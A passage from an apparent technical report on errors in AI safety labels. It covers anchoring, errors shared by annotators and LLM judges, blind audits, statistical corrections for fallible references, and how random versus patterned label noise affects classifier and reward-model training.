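The original labels for how the agent failed matched the audited ones 86.5% of the time, while labels from people working from scratch matched only 67.3%. Anchoring would produce this gap, and its effect would probably be strongest where the categories are hardest to tell apart, as they are here. But two other explanations are also plausible. The records are synthetic, and the software that wrote them started from a planned failure, so the original labels may have been better informed than a newcomer's. The reviewers also changed a label only if the record didn't adequately support it, so a label could stay even if they would have chosen a different one. The safe/unsafe labels had no comparable test, so the low number of changes to them can't be checked in the same way.

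Anchoring can make a model look more accurate without changing the accuracy of the human labels. Suppose a model and an annotator are each wrong on 10% of items and their errors are unrelated, so they disagree on 18% of items. Now suppose the annotator sees the model's suggestion first, accepts it without checking half the time, and labels the other half independently. The annotator's error rate is still 10%, but the share of items that both get wrong rises from 1% to 5.5%, so disagreement falls to 9%. A test that treated these human labels as correct would therefore put the model's error rate at 9%, compared with 18% using independent labels.

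The reviewers in the *CourtGuard* audit faced a stronger form of this pressure because they were judging the tool's argument for changing the label. Requiring all three to agree guards against one careless reviewer, but the same bad argument could still persuade all three.

### Errors that people and models share

When people and models both depart from a reference, the item may be ambiguous, they may share a misreading, or the reference may be wrong. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, adopt the first explanation. They assume that errors caused by an ambiguous task will show up in both people's and models' labels, and use the human error rate to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task. If people's error rate is *h* and the model's is *m*, their estimate is

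error due to the task = m × h / (h + m)

They attribute the rest to the model. On rating scales, they apply the formula separately to near misses and to larger errors. They call the task's share "systematic" and the model's share "random", but a model that marked every refusal unsafe would make a systematic error in this report's sense, even if no person did the same.

The formula uses only the two overall error rates, so it can't show whether people and the model err on the same items. If both rates are 10%, it attributes five percentage points of error to the task, whether a person and a model mislabel the same 100 refusals or have no errors in common.

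Xu and colleagues tested the method on four education tasks, such as rating how far a teacher builds on a student's remark. Two graduate students supplied the human labels. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on every task. Nearly all of the improvement came from the model's share of the error, while the task's share changed by less than one percentage point. The researchers take this as support for the method, but the formula would tend to give that result whatever caused the improvement. If people's error rate is 10% and the model's falls from 40% to 30%, the task's share goes from 8% to 7.5% and the model's from 32% to 22.5%, so 95% of the improvement is assigned to the model.

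A survey provides better support. The two students ranked the tasks by how clear the categories were, and they made more errors of the matching type on the tasks they found less clear. With only two people and four tasks, this evidence is suggestive at best.

Treating shared errors in safety labels as ambiguity could mean overlooking a bias that has spread from people to models. For example, the dialect classifiers made the same errors as the annotators whose labels they were trained on, yet many of the tweets were apparently clear enough to annotators who knew the dialect. Ambiguity is a better explanation when people and models disagree among themselves. If nearly all of them confidently choose the same label and the reference label differs, a shared misreading or a mistake in the reference is more likely.

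## Detecting and correcting a biased reference

If every source of labels shares the reference's bias, the labels contain no trace of it. Take the 1,000 replies from the earlier example, and suppose the reference, all the annotators and an LLM judge mark the same 100 refusals unsafe. Two different worlds would produce these labels:

- In one, the safety policy covers only harmful content. The 100 refusals are safe, and every source is wrong about them.
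- In the other, the policy also bans lecturing the user. The 100 refusals all lecture, and every source is right.

The replies and the labels are identical in both worlds, so any calculation on them gives the same answer in both. That includes agreement rates, confusion matrices and tests on held-out items. Bayes' rule makes the same point:

odds that all are wrong, after seeing the labels = odds before × P(labels | all wrong) / P(labels | all right)

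The two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same however many labels the analyst collects. Reading the policy might settle this case, but the policy is information from outside the labels.

The same problem arises when judges are noisy. In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) model a judge who reviews an existing label. If the label is right and no bias affects the judge, the judge supports it with probability σ(w), where σ converts a number into a probability and *w* is how well the judge tells right labels from wrong ones. If the label is wrong and a bias favours it, the judge supports it with probability σ(−w + d), where *d* is the strength of the bias. When d = 2w, the two probabilities are equal.

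Suppose w = 1, so the judge supports the label 73% of the time in either case. Before any review, the label has a 70% chance of being right, and the bias has a separate 20% chance of being active. If 15 of 20 reviews support the label, an analyst who treats the reviews as independent evidence would put the odds that the label is right at more than 50,000 to one. An analyst who allows for the bias would put the probability at about 90%, and further reviews would leave it there.

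Real judges can come close to this. LLMBar tests whether judges can pick the reply that better follows an instruction, and part of it is designed to mislead them. On that part, Yang and colleagues found that follow-up judgements supported correct first choices 68.8% of the time and incorrect ones 68.5%. A hundred supportive judgements in a row, if treated as independent, would raise the odds that a choice was correct by only about 50%.

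### Information from outside the labels

A developer can check a reference for bias by constructing cases with known answers. For example, the developer can write plain refusals of harmful requests, which the policy clearly allows, and mix them in with real replies. If the reference marks many of these refusals unsafe, it is biased. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's apology test worked this way, since two replies that differ only in an apology are equally safe by design. Such tests can only find biases that somebody thought to look for, and a reference that handles simple constructed cases may still fail on messier real ones.

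Consequences can also expose a wrong label. If an AI agent's run was labelled safe but the customer's files have disappeared, the label was wrong no matter how many judges agreed on it. However, this evidence usually exposes only harmful behaviour that was labelled safe. If a filter blocks a reply, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm, and a wrongly flagged refusal leaves no damage to notice.

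A third option is to add judges with different weaknesses. Yang and colleagues prove that a new source can separate the two explanations above if the bias affects it differently. For example, a judge with w = 1 and without the bias supports right labels 73% of the time and wrong ones 27% of the time, so each supportive verdict multiplies the odds that the label is right by 2.7.

The new judge doesn't have to be accurate. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) shows that under ideal conditions a judge who is right 30% of the time is as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, because an analyst who knows the first judge's accuracy can reverse its verdicts. On RewardBench 2, a test with 174 automated judges, using all of them gave better probability estimates than using only the five most accurate, with an average penalty for misplaced confidence of 0.006 compared with 0.013.

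But Li uses correct labels to estimate how far to trust each judge, and a biased reference would distort those estimates. Suppose 150 refusals are all safe, but the reference marks 100 of them unsafe. A flawless judge would then agree with the reference on only a third of the refusals. An analyst who calibrated judges separately on refusals would conclude that this judge is usually wrong about them and reverse its correct verdicts.

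### Blind audits

The most direct check on a reference is a blind audit, in which someone labels a random sample of items without seeing the existing labels. The sample must include items on which the annotator and the reference agree. If the two agree everywhere but are wrong on 10% of items, there are no disagreements to review, but an accurate auditor who checks 30 random items has only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of finding no errors.

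An audit that finds no errors puts an upper limit on the error rate but doesn't show that it is zero. If 30 checks find no errors, the auditor can rule out error rates above about 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. The auditor would need about 300 such checks to rule out rates above 1%.

An analyst who suspects a particular feature can check it more efficiently by stratifying, which means dividing the items by that feature and sampling each group separately. In the running example, all 100 shared errors are among the 150 refusals. A random sample of five refusals has only a 0.4% chance of containing none of these errors, compared with 4% for a random sample of 30 replies from the whole dataset.

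The overall error rate must then weight each group by its size:

estimated error rate = Σ (group's share of all items × share of its audited items that are wrong)

Suppose the auditor checks 30 refusals and finds 20 errors, then checks 30 other replies and finds none. The estimated error rate is 0.15 × 67% + 0.85 × 0%, or 10%. Dividing the 20 errors by all 60 checks would give 33%. The weighted estimate is unbiased even if the suspected feature turns out to be irrelevant, as long as the auditor samples at random within each group.

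The audit depends mostly on random sampling. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, work out what the audited labels establish without it. In this example, they establish only that the dataset has between 20 and 960 errors, since any of the 940 unaudited labels could be wrong.

Stratifying can also waste effort if every group gets the same number of checks. The 30 checks on other replies found no errors, but the error rate in that group could still be as high as 9.5%, which would mean about 80 more errors. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of a language model's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when they split the checks equally among the groups and 2.46 points when they split them in proportion to group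 size.

The most precise allocation gives more checks to groups that are large or that mix right and wrong labels, but nobody knows the mix beforehand. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a pilot of ten checks per group. If the pilot finds seven errors among ten refusals and none among ten other replies, their rule puts about 27% of the remaining checks on refusals and 73% on other replies. Other replies get more checks because there are far more of them, even though the refusals are more mixed.

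An auditor who had the same training as the annotators will share their errors and so miss them. The auditor should instead be someone who learned the policy separately and can point to the rule behind each decision. Where the auditor's label differs from the reference label, a third person should judge both without knowing which source each came from.

### Correcting for known error rates

Auditors make mistakes too. If their error rates are known, an analyst can correct for them. Choi and colleagues derive a correction for the case where a fallible person supplies the reference for an LLM judge. Let *s* be the share of truly unsafe replies that the person marks unsafe (the catch rate), and let *f* be the share of truly safe replies that the person marks unsafe (the false-alarm rate). For safety labels, the equations are

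P(judge "unsafe", person "unsafe") = s·u + f·v

P(judge "unsafe", person "safe") = (1 − s)·u + (1 − f)·v

Here *u* is the share of all replies that are truly unsafe and that the judge marks unsafe, and *v* is the share of all replies that are truly safe but that the judge marks unsafe. The analyst can count the frequencies on the left-hand sides, which leaves two equations with two unknowns.

Suppose 20% of replies are unsafe, and the person and the judge each have a 90% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Both label 17% of replies unsafe, and the judge alone labels another 9% unsafe. Measured against the person's labels, the judge seems to catch only 65% of unsafe replies. Solving the equations gives u = 18% and v = 8%. The person marks 26% of replies unsafe, and correcting for the person's known error rates gives a true share of (0.26 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 20%. The judge's catch rate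 is therefore 18 / 20, or 90%, which matches the rate we assumed.

The correction assumes conditional independence, so shared errors distort its results. If the person and the judge were both wrong on 3% of safe replies, instead of the 1% that chance would produce, the judge's corrected catch rate would be 100% and its false-alarm rate 7.5%. The judge would look better than it is, and nothing in the result would reveal the mistake. With an overlap of 5%, the corrected catch rate would be 110%, which is impossible, so the analyst could tell that an assumption had failed.

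Choi and colleagues didn't test this correction, because their experiments used questions with exact answers. They did find that calibrating a judge often isn't worthwhile. Even with perfect human labels and free judge verdicts, calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than auditing answers directly in only six of 56 pairings of a judge with another model. On a second set of questions, which included images, it never did. Calibrating one judge that was right 84% of the time took about four times as many human labels as a direct audit.

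Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, address a different problem, which is that a small human sample gives only a rough estimate of a judge's error rates. They combine a few replies labelled by both a person and the judge with many labelled by the judge alone. The unknowns are the share of unsafe replies θ, the judge's catch rate T and its false-alarm rate F. Their method chooses the values that maximise

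n₁₁ log(θT) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − T)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)F) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − F)) + m₁ log q + m₀ log(1 − q)

where q = θT + (1 − θ)F is the chance that the judge says "unsafe". Each *n* counts replies with a given pair of labels, the person's first and the judge's second, with 1 for "unsafe". The counts m₁ and m₀ are the judge's "unsafe" and "safe" labels on the other replies.

The new requirement is that T and F stay within limits set by the human sample. For example, if people marked 20 replies unsafe and the judge caught 18 of them, T must lie between about 78% and 94%. The limits keep a small sample from producing implausible error rates. Shen and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF data to estimate how often a chatbot gave unsafe replies, and the limits reduced the average squared error by around 9% compared with leading alternatives. Grouping replies by the judge's confidence and setting separate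 limits for each group reduced the error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce.

These gains come from reducing random variation in the estimate. The method treats human labels as the truth, so it can't correct a bias in them. If people and the judge wrongly mark the same 100 refusals unsafe, the method will estimate that the judge makes no errors and that 30% of replies are unsafe, when the true figure is 20%.

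### Several imperfect labels

With three or more sources, an analyst may not need to know any error rates beforehand, but the Dawid–Skene model works only if the sources' errors are independent. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) relaxes that assumption, requiring independence only among items with the same true label and the same recorded features, such as length, topic or difficulty. The sources' errors may therefore be correlated, as long as the recorded features account for the correlation.

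Their method first estimates each source's catch rate *s* and false-alarm rate *f* for each combination of features. It then converts each label x, coded 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", into

M = (x − f) / (s − f)

With a 90% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, "unsafe" becomes 1.125 and "safe" becomes −0.125. The average is then exactly 1 over truly unsafe items and exactly 0 over truly safe ones. For three sources, Egami and Shin combine the results as

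H = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

This has the same averages, and a small error in one source's estimated rates barely affects it. An analyst can use H in place of the true label, for example to test whether one chatbot gives more unsafe replies than another.

Egami and Shin tested their method in simulations where the independence assumption held. They simulated labels for 12,973 political advertisements and estimated how tone differed between Facebook and television. Their method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time, compared with only 1.8% for intervals based on a majority vote of three labels.

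On real labels, the method performed worse but still helped. Three language models labelled 1,412 online complaints in China according to whether they accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. In repeated samples, the new method's 95% intervals contained the result from expert labels 86.2% of the time, compared with 15% to 57% when the analysis used a single model's labels. Two of the three models were versions of GPT-4, although Egami and Shin recommend using different model families. They also recommend including people who can't see the models' labels, since people may make different mistakes from the models, even if they are less accurate.

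Recording the right feature doesn't help when sources share a misreading. Suppose all three sources mark the same 100 of the 150 refusals unsafe, and the analyst records which replies are refusals. The sources agree on every refusal, so the model estimates that 100 refusals are unsafe and that no source made an error. Adding a fourth source that shares the misreading and checking for independence wouldn't reveal the problem either.

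Egami and Shin show how to correct the estimate using a blind audit, which makes it valid even when errors are dependent. If the three sources put the unsafe share at 30%, and an audit of 100 random replies finds ten wrongly marked unsafe and no other errors, the corrected estimate is 20%. The correction requires accurate audit labels and a known chance of selecting each item. The multiple labels then only make the estimate more precise.

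### Modelling the shared error

Another approach is to estimate how far the reference shares the judges' errors. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) does this using numerical scores from at least two judges and at least two reference sets. In its model, a judge's score is the sum of the item's true quality *t* (for safety, this would be how harmful a reply really is), an error *c* that all judges share, and the judge's own noise. A reference score has the same parts, but contains an unknown amount of *c*.

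The inputs are covariances, which measure how closely two sets of scores move together. Let K be the covariance between two judges, M₁ and M₂ the covariances between the judges' average score and each reference, and P the covariance between the two references. The variance of true quality is then

variance of t = (K·P − M₁·M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)

Subtracting the variance of true quality from K gives the variance of the shared error, and subtracting it from M₁ gives the covariance between the first reference and the shared error. For example, if K = 1.8, M₁ = 1.2, M₂ = 1.6 and P = 1.15, the variance of true quality is 0.15 / 0.15 = 1. The shared error then has a variance of 0.8, and its covariance is 0.2 with the first reference and 0.6 with the second. The second reference is therefore more contaminated by the judges' shared error.

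The formula fails in the two-worlds case. If a further bias affects all the judges and references equally, it adds the same amount to every covariance. Adding 0.5 to each of the four inputs gives a quality variance of 1.5 and leaves the references' covariances with the shared error unchanged. Sunkavalli proves that this always happens, so the model's quality variance includes any universal bias, and its output shows no sign of the error.

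The method also hasn't yet worked on real data. It requires every pair of judges to have the same covariance, and Sunkavalli provides a test of this, in which a higher score means the pairs are more unequal. Both real panels failed:

| Panel | Items | Test score | Highest acceptable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human raters | 431 stories | 0.589 | 0.247 |
| Six LLM judges | 499 answers to school maths and science questions | 0.175 | 0.064 |

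For the LLM panel, Sunkavalli built artificial references whose correlations with the judges' shared error were 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Applying the formula despite the failed test gave estimates of 0.887, 0.960 and 1.026. The uncorrelated reference looked badly contaminated, and the last estimate was impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The failed test had therefore correctly indicated that the formula was unreliable here. Sunkavalli also shows that the correlations can't be recovered when all the scores are ordered categories, which would rule out using the formula on ordinary safe/unsafe labels.

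JABER, the method by Yang and colleagues, chooses the next step for one item rather than trying to measure the bias across a dataset. It can accept the label, ask for another review, obtain a new label, send the item to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved. To choose, it keeps a running probability for each combination of "the label is right or wrong" and "the bias is active or not". Reviews, new labels, arbitration and final mistakes all cost money, so JABER uses the probabilities to find the step with the lowest expected total cost, allowing for the steps that might follow.

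Yang and colleagues tested this on 40 factual claims, eight of which started with the wrong label. Language models reviewed the labels after reading a shared background note, which was sometimes false. One false claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The note gave the date as 22 September, and both the reviewing model and the relabelling model accepted the claim. JABER gave this wrong label a 76% probability of being correct, but still sent the claim to an arbitrator that looked up the evidence without seeing the note and labelled it correctly.

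JABER made no errors on the 40 claims, but four simpler procedures also made none, and one of them took exactly the same steps as JABER. A version that ignored shared bias made one error. The *Hobbit* case suggests that access to an arbitrator who hadn't seen the note mattered more than the details of the planning.

Using JABER also requires knowing how accurate each source is and how strongly the bias affects it. In a test on health questions, calibration estimated the accuracy of the replacement labels at 72.7%, but it was 80%. JABER left every question unresolved, even where accepting the replacement labels would have been the better choice.

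### Comparing the methods

All five methods depend on information or assumptions that the labels being corrected can't supply.

| Method | Labels needed | What must be known or assumed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | A person's and a judge's labels on the same items | The person's error rates; errors independent of the judge's |
| Shen and colleagues | A small human sample and many judge labels | Human labels are correct; the limits contain the judge's true error rates |
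| Egami and Shin | Three or more labels per item | Errors are independent once recorded features are taken into account; at least one source is better than chance |
| Sunkavalli | Numerical scores from two or more judges and two or more references | One shared error that affects all judges equally |
| Yang and colleagues | A starting label and further checks, one at a time | Each source's accuracy and sensitivity to the bias; how likely the bias is |

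Shen and colleagues' method solves the wrong problem for a developer who suspects that the reference is biased, and Sunkavalli's isn't ready for safety labels. Choi and colleagues' correction is simple, but it requires first measuring the person's error rates against trusted labels, which may be biased too. Egami and Shin's method has the best evidence on real labels, though not on safety labels, and it can use a blind audit to correct its mistakes. The audit is also the easiest option to justify on its own, because it needs only random sampling and an auditor who doesn't share the bias.

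### How much shared error would change the conclusion

When the amount of shared error is unknown, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to work out how much of it would overturn a conclusion. The conclusion is fairly safe if that amount is implausibly large, but the analyst needs better evidence if a small amount would be enough.

Suppose an annotator disagrees with the reference on 4% of items, and the developer concludes that the annotator's error rate is below 5%. In the worst case, the annotator is wrong in every disagreement. By the disagreement formula, the true error rate is then 4% plus the share of items on which the annotator and the reference are both wrong. If that share is 1%, the true error rate is 5% and the developer's conclusion is false.

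Comparisons between annotators can be sturdier, because both face the same reference. For annotators A and B,

A's error rate − B's error rate = (A's disagreement − B's disagreement) − 2 × (errors B shares with the reference − errors A shares with it)

In the earlier example, A disagreed with the biased reference on 18% of items and B on none, so B looked much better. The formula shows that B's lead disappears if B shares the reference's errors on nine percentage points more of the items than A does. B shared them on 10% of items and A on 1%, so their true error rates were equal.

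The same calculation shows how large the audit should be. B can't share more errors than the reference makes, so B's lead is safe if the reference is wrong on less than 9% of items. If a sound auditor checked 32 random reference labels and found no errors, that would rule out an error rate of 9% or more with 95% confidence.

An estimate of the share of unsafe replies can be much more sensitive to an error in the judge's assumed false-alarm rate than to an error in its assumed catch rate. Suppose a judge marks 10% of replies unsafe, and we assume it has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The estimated share of unsafe replies is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 5.9%. If the catch rate is really 80%, the estimate rises only to 6.7%. If the false-alarm rate is really 8%, it falls to 2.4%. A conclusion that more than 5% of replies are unsafe would be wrong if the false-alarm rate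 were above 5.8%. Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for their own method, in which a small mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate causes about 19 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the catch rate when 5% of replies are unsafe.

An analyst can also vary the assumed error rate for replies with one suspect feature, such as refusal. Suppose the reference marks 6% of chatbot X's replies unsafe and 9% of chatbot Y's, but X refuses 10% of requests and Y refuses 30%. If the reference wrongly marks 15% of refusals unsafe, this accounts for 1.5 percentage points of X's figure and 4.5 of Y's. Both chatbots' true rates would then be 4.5%, and the apparent difference would come entirely from mislabeled refusals. If blind checks of 19 randomly chosen refusals found no errors, the analyst could rule out a 15% error rate at the 95% level.

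## Effects of each kind of error on training

A developer may still be able to train a good model on safety labels that contain some errors. A model that sees many similar replies learns the label they usually carry, so random errors tend to cancel out. Systematic errors don't cancel out, because they follow a pattern that the model learns.

### What a classifier learns from noisy labels

Let *p* be the true chance that a reply with given content is unsafe, *a* the rate at which annotators mark safe replies unsafe, and *c* the rate at which they mark unsafe replies safe. A reply gets the label "unsafe" if it is unsafe and labelled correctly, or safe and labelled wrongly:

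P(label "unsafe") = (1 − c)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − c)p

A classifier trained on enough of these labels learns this observed chance instead of *p*. If *a* and *c* are both 10%, the observed chance ranges from 10% to 90%, and it is above 50% exactly when *p* is above 50%. The 50% threshold is preserved whenever *a* and *c* are equal and below 50%, so a classifier that flags every reply above 50% makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels.

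Unequal rates move the boundary. As Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) show in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, the observed chance reaches 50% when

p = (1/2 − a) / (1 − a − c)

If annotators label 30% of safe replies as unsafe and 10% of unsafe replies as safe, the classifier starts flagging replies when their probability of being unsafe reaches 33%. With the rates swapped, the threshold rises to 67%. The classifier still gets clear-cut replies right, but it is too strict on borderline ones in the first case and too lenient in the second.

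When error rates depend on content, the classifier can get clear-cut replies wrong too. In the running example of 1,000 replies, annotator A flips 10% of labels at random and annotator C marks a random 12.5% of safe replies unsafe. With either annotator, no kind of safe reply has more than a 12.5% chance of being labelled unsafe, so a classifier trained on many such labels would make no errors. Annotator B marks two-thirds of refusals unsafe. A classifier that recognises refusals would learn that they have a 67% chance of being labelled unsafe and would flag all 150, including the 50 that B labelled correctly. Its error rate would be 15%, compared with 10% in B's labels.

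Random errors increase the number of labels needed for training. They multiply the labelled difference between safe and unsafe replies by 1 − a − c, where a and c are the flip rates for the two classes, and sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels. Matching the precision of perfect labels therefore takes about 1/(1 − a − c)² times as many labels, which is 1.56 times with 10% random flips, 2.8 times with 20% and 25 times with 40%. The factor 1 − a − c also appears in Natarajan and colleagues' bound on a classifier's error. This estimate of the labels needed is only a rule of thumb, and rare harms need more. If 5% of some kind of reply is unsafe, estimating that share with 10% flips takes about four times as many labels as it would with perfect labels.

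### Correcting the loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits the label. Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary loss ℓ with a corrected loss L that has the right average despite the wrong labels. For a truly unsafe reply and a truly safe one, this requires

(1 − c)·L(unsafe) + c·L(safe) = ℓ(unsafe)

a·L(unsafe) + (1 − a)·L(safe) = ℓ(safe)

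Solving the two equations gives

L(unsafe) = [(1 − a)·ℓ(unsafe) − c·ℓ(safe)] / (1 − a − c)

L(safe) = [(1 − c)·ℓ(safe) − a·ℓ(unsafe)] / (1 − a − c)

Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of safe replies and 10% of unsafe ones, and the model gives a reply a 90% chance of being unsafe. The usual logarithmic loss is 0.11 if the label is "unsafe" and 2.30 if it is "safe". Correcting for the error rates changes these losses to −0.17 and 2.58. If the reply is truly unsafe, nine labels in ten give a loss of −0.17 and one gives 2.58. The average is 0.11, the same as the uncorrected loss with perfect labels.

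A simpler method keeps the ordinary loss but multiplies it by (1 + c − a)/2 for "unsafe" labels and (1 + a − c)/2 for "safe" ones. For annotator C, the weights are 0.44 and 0.56, because some of C's "unsafe" labels are false alarms. On one artificial dataset, Natarajan and colleagues' methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted. Researchers later extended the corrected loss to more than two classes. *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* notes that the "backward" correction is the same method.

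Both formulas contain the error rates, but an analyst doesn't have to know them beforehand. In their experiments, Natarajan and colleagues tuned them by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping those that work best on held-out data. Confident learning or neighbouring labels can also supply estimates, but these can be far off. If the analyst uses a′ and c′ in place of the true rates, the corrected classifier's boundary lies at

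p = 1/2 + [(a′ − a) − (c′ − c)] / [2(1 − a − c)]

When both true rates are 10%, overestimating *a* by ten percentage points moves the boundary from 50% to 56%. When both are 30%, the same mistake moves it to 62.5%. Equal mistakes in the two rates leave the boundary at 50%, but the predicted probabilities will still be wrong.

No single pair of error rates can correct B's labels. Over all replies, B's rates are a = 12.5% and c = 0, and the correction lowers the estimated chance that a refusal is unsafe only from 67% to 62%. A separate rate for refusals would lower it to zero, but the analyst must first know that B mislabels refusals. If B had marked every refusal unsafe, 1 − a − c would be zero for refusals, and no correction could recover the truth.

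The same algebra works for preference labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on pairs of replies in which annotators have marked the better one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a robust version that assumes a share ε of the pairs are the wrong way round:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss with the pair reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 50% the divisor is zero, because the labels carry no information. The guide puts most real noise rates between 5% and 20%. This version uses one rate for every pair, so it can't correct a preference that annotators apply only to refusals.

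### Soft labels and separate outputs

A majority vote turns a three-to-two split and a unanimous verdict into the same label. A soft label keeps the difference by using the share of annotators as the target. If three of five annotators say "unsafe", the target is 0.6, and the loss for a predicted chance *q* is

−[0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q)]

which is smallest at q = 0.6. Training on the five labels separately gives the same average loss, so a developer who has kept the individual labels gets this benefit anyway.

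Soft labels record how much annotators disagree but not why. A target of 0.1 could mean that a tenth of people object to the reply, or that everyone accepts it and one label in ten is a slip. If annotators like B flag two-thirds of refusals, a model trained on the soft labels learns that refusals are probably unsafe.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a coarser alternative, a third label called "controversial". The developers noticed that doubling the share of safe examples in the training data made their safety classifier more permissive. They trained some versions on extra safe examples and others on extra unsafe ones, then compared the two groups to find the borderline cases.

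Another option is to give each annotator a separate output. A shared network turns the reply *x* into a list of numbers h(x), and each annotator *j* has their own weights:

P(j says "unsafe") = σ(bⱼ + wⱼ·h(x))

The toxicity model that Orlikowski and colleagues used to test demographic groups had this structure, with a separate output for each annotator. B's output would label refusals unsafe, while the outputs for annotators who label them correctly could still label them safe. After training, the developer can decide whose outputs to average, and can change that decision without collecting new labels. However, each annotator must supply enough labels to fit the weights, and the developer can't tell from an output whether it reflects a mistake or a considered view. Keeping views separate also doesn't always improve predictions. NUTMEG's group labels helped with politeness but not with offensiveness.

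### Random and patterned errors at the same rate

Several experiments have compared the two kinds of error while holding the number of wrong labels fixed. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied how strong models learn from the labels of weaker ones, reports an early one. The researchers set up a test on science questions in which the strong "student" could reproduce its weak supervisor's predictions exactly. Trained on those predictions, the student became hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers instead used correct labels and flipped enough at random to match the supervisor's error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to the supervisor's own labels, the student became about as accurate as the supervisor had been without the flips, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic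 ones.

The researchers also flipped equal numbers of labels on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts and randomly chosen prompts. Models quickly learned the errors on long prompts, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. In the most extreme test, every prompt stated the supervisor's label. The student then closed only 0.2% of the gap between its supervisor and a student trained on correct labels, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. In the paper's main experiments, the strongest students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller students did. The researchers warn that this trend may not continue, because very capable models could be very good at imitating people.

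Li and Cai (2026) show mathematically in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a simple linear student inherits the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In their example, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of either 3 or 6, so the most accurate annotator may not be the best one to train on. They also prove that unlabelled data can't in general reveal which supervisor is better for the student, but that a limited number of correct labels can.

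*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors that rely on a misleading cue, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. The cue fails on a minority of images. A student with enough labels beats its supervisor if the minority's share is the same in the supervisor's and the student's training data, but if the shares differ, it may not, even with unlimited labels. When the supervisor had learned from unbalanced images, the student's gain shrank as its own images became more balanced, probably because the supervisor mislabeled more of them.

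Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared the two kinds of error more directly. They fine-tuned a model called Laya to sort messages, for example by choosing the department that should handle a customer's request. They corrupted some of its 2,818 training labels, either by choosing a wrong option at random or by always using the wrong option most easily confused with the right one. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed on 1,065 uncorrupted test items, for Laya and for a simple classifier based on word and character counts.

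| Wrong labels | Laya | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | −0.2 | −3.1 |
| 20%, random | −3.4 | −6.9 |
| 20%, most confusable option | −7.4 | −10.1 |
| 40%, random | −8.7 | −19.5 |

For Laya, patterned errors reduced performance more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. Each Laya figure comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap. But the patterned errors were milder than B's, because about 80% of the labels for each option were still right.

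Models also seem to copy the systematic errors of LLM labellers. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) trained a model on an LLM's labels for names in text, then compared the two on new texts. The LLM had also made an error on about 79% of the names the model missed, but on only 55% of those it found and gave the wrong type. Some of this overlap may come from names that are hard for any model, so these shares probably overstate how many of its errors the model learned from the LLM's labels.

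### Reward models

Random label errors can greatly narrow the gap between a reward model's scores for better and worse replies before the usual accuracy test shows a problem. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped preference labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on the altered data. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But its average score gap halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

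Wu then tested two patterned errors, each reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the clearest pairs left most of it intact. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. This is a problem for safety labelling, because annotators are most likely to share misreadings of borderline replies.

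Noise on close pairs is much less harmful if the labels still favour the better reply more often than not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a standard preference model, in which labels become less reliable as two options get closer but still tend to favour the better one. This noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, yet performance followed nearly the same trend as with clean labels. The researchers suggest that averaging out the noise requires more comparisons.

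Some systematic errors have little effect on training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences. Shifting the ratings systematically made almost no difference, whereas increasing random errors from 25% to 75% of labels lowered the score on a standard benchmark from 0.804 to 0.722. A reward model has to learn which reply is better, and a consistent shift in the ratings can leave that order unchanged. An annotator who is equally strict about everything may therefore do little damage to a reward model, but could do much more to a classifier trained on safe/unsafe labels.

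### Optimising against human error

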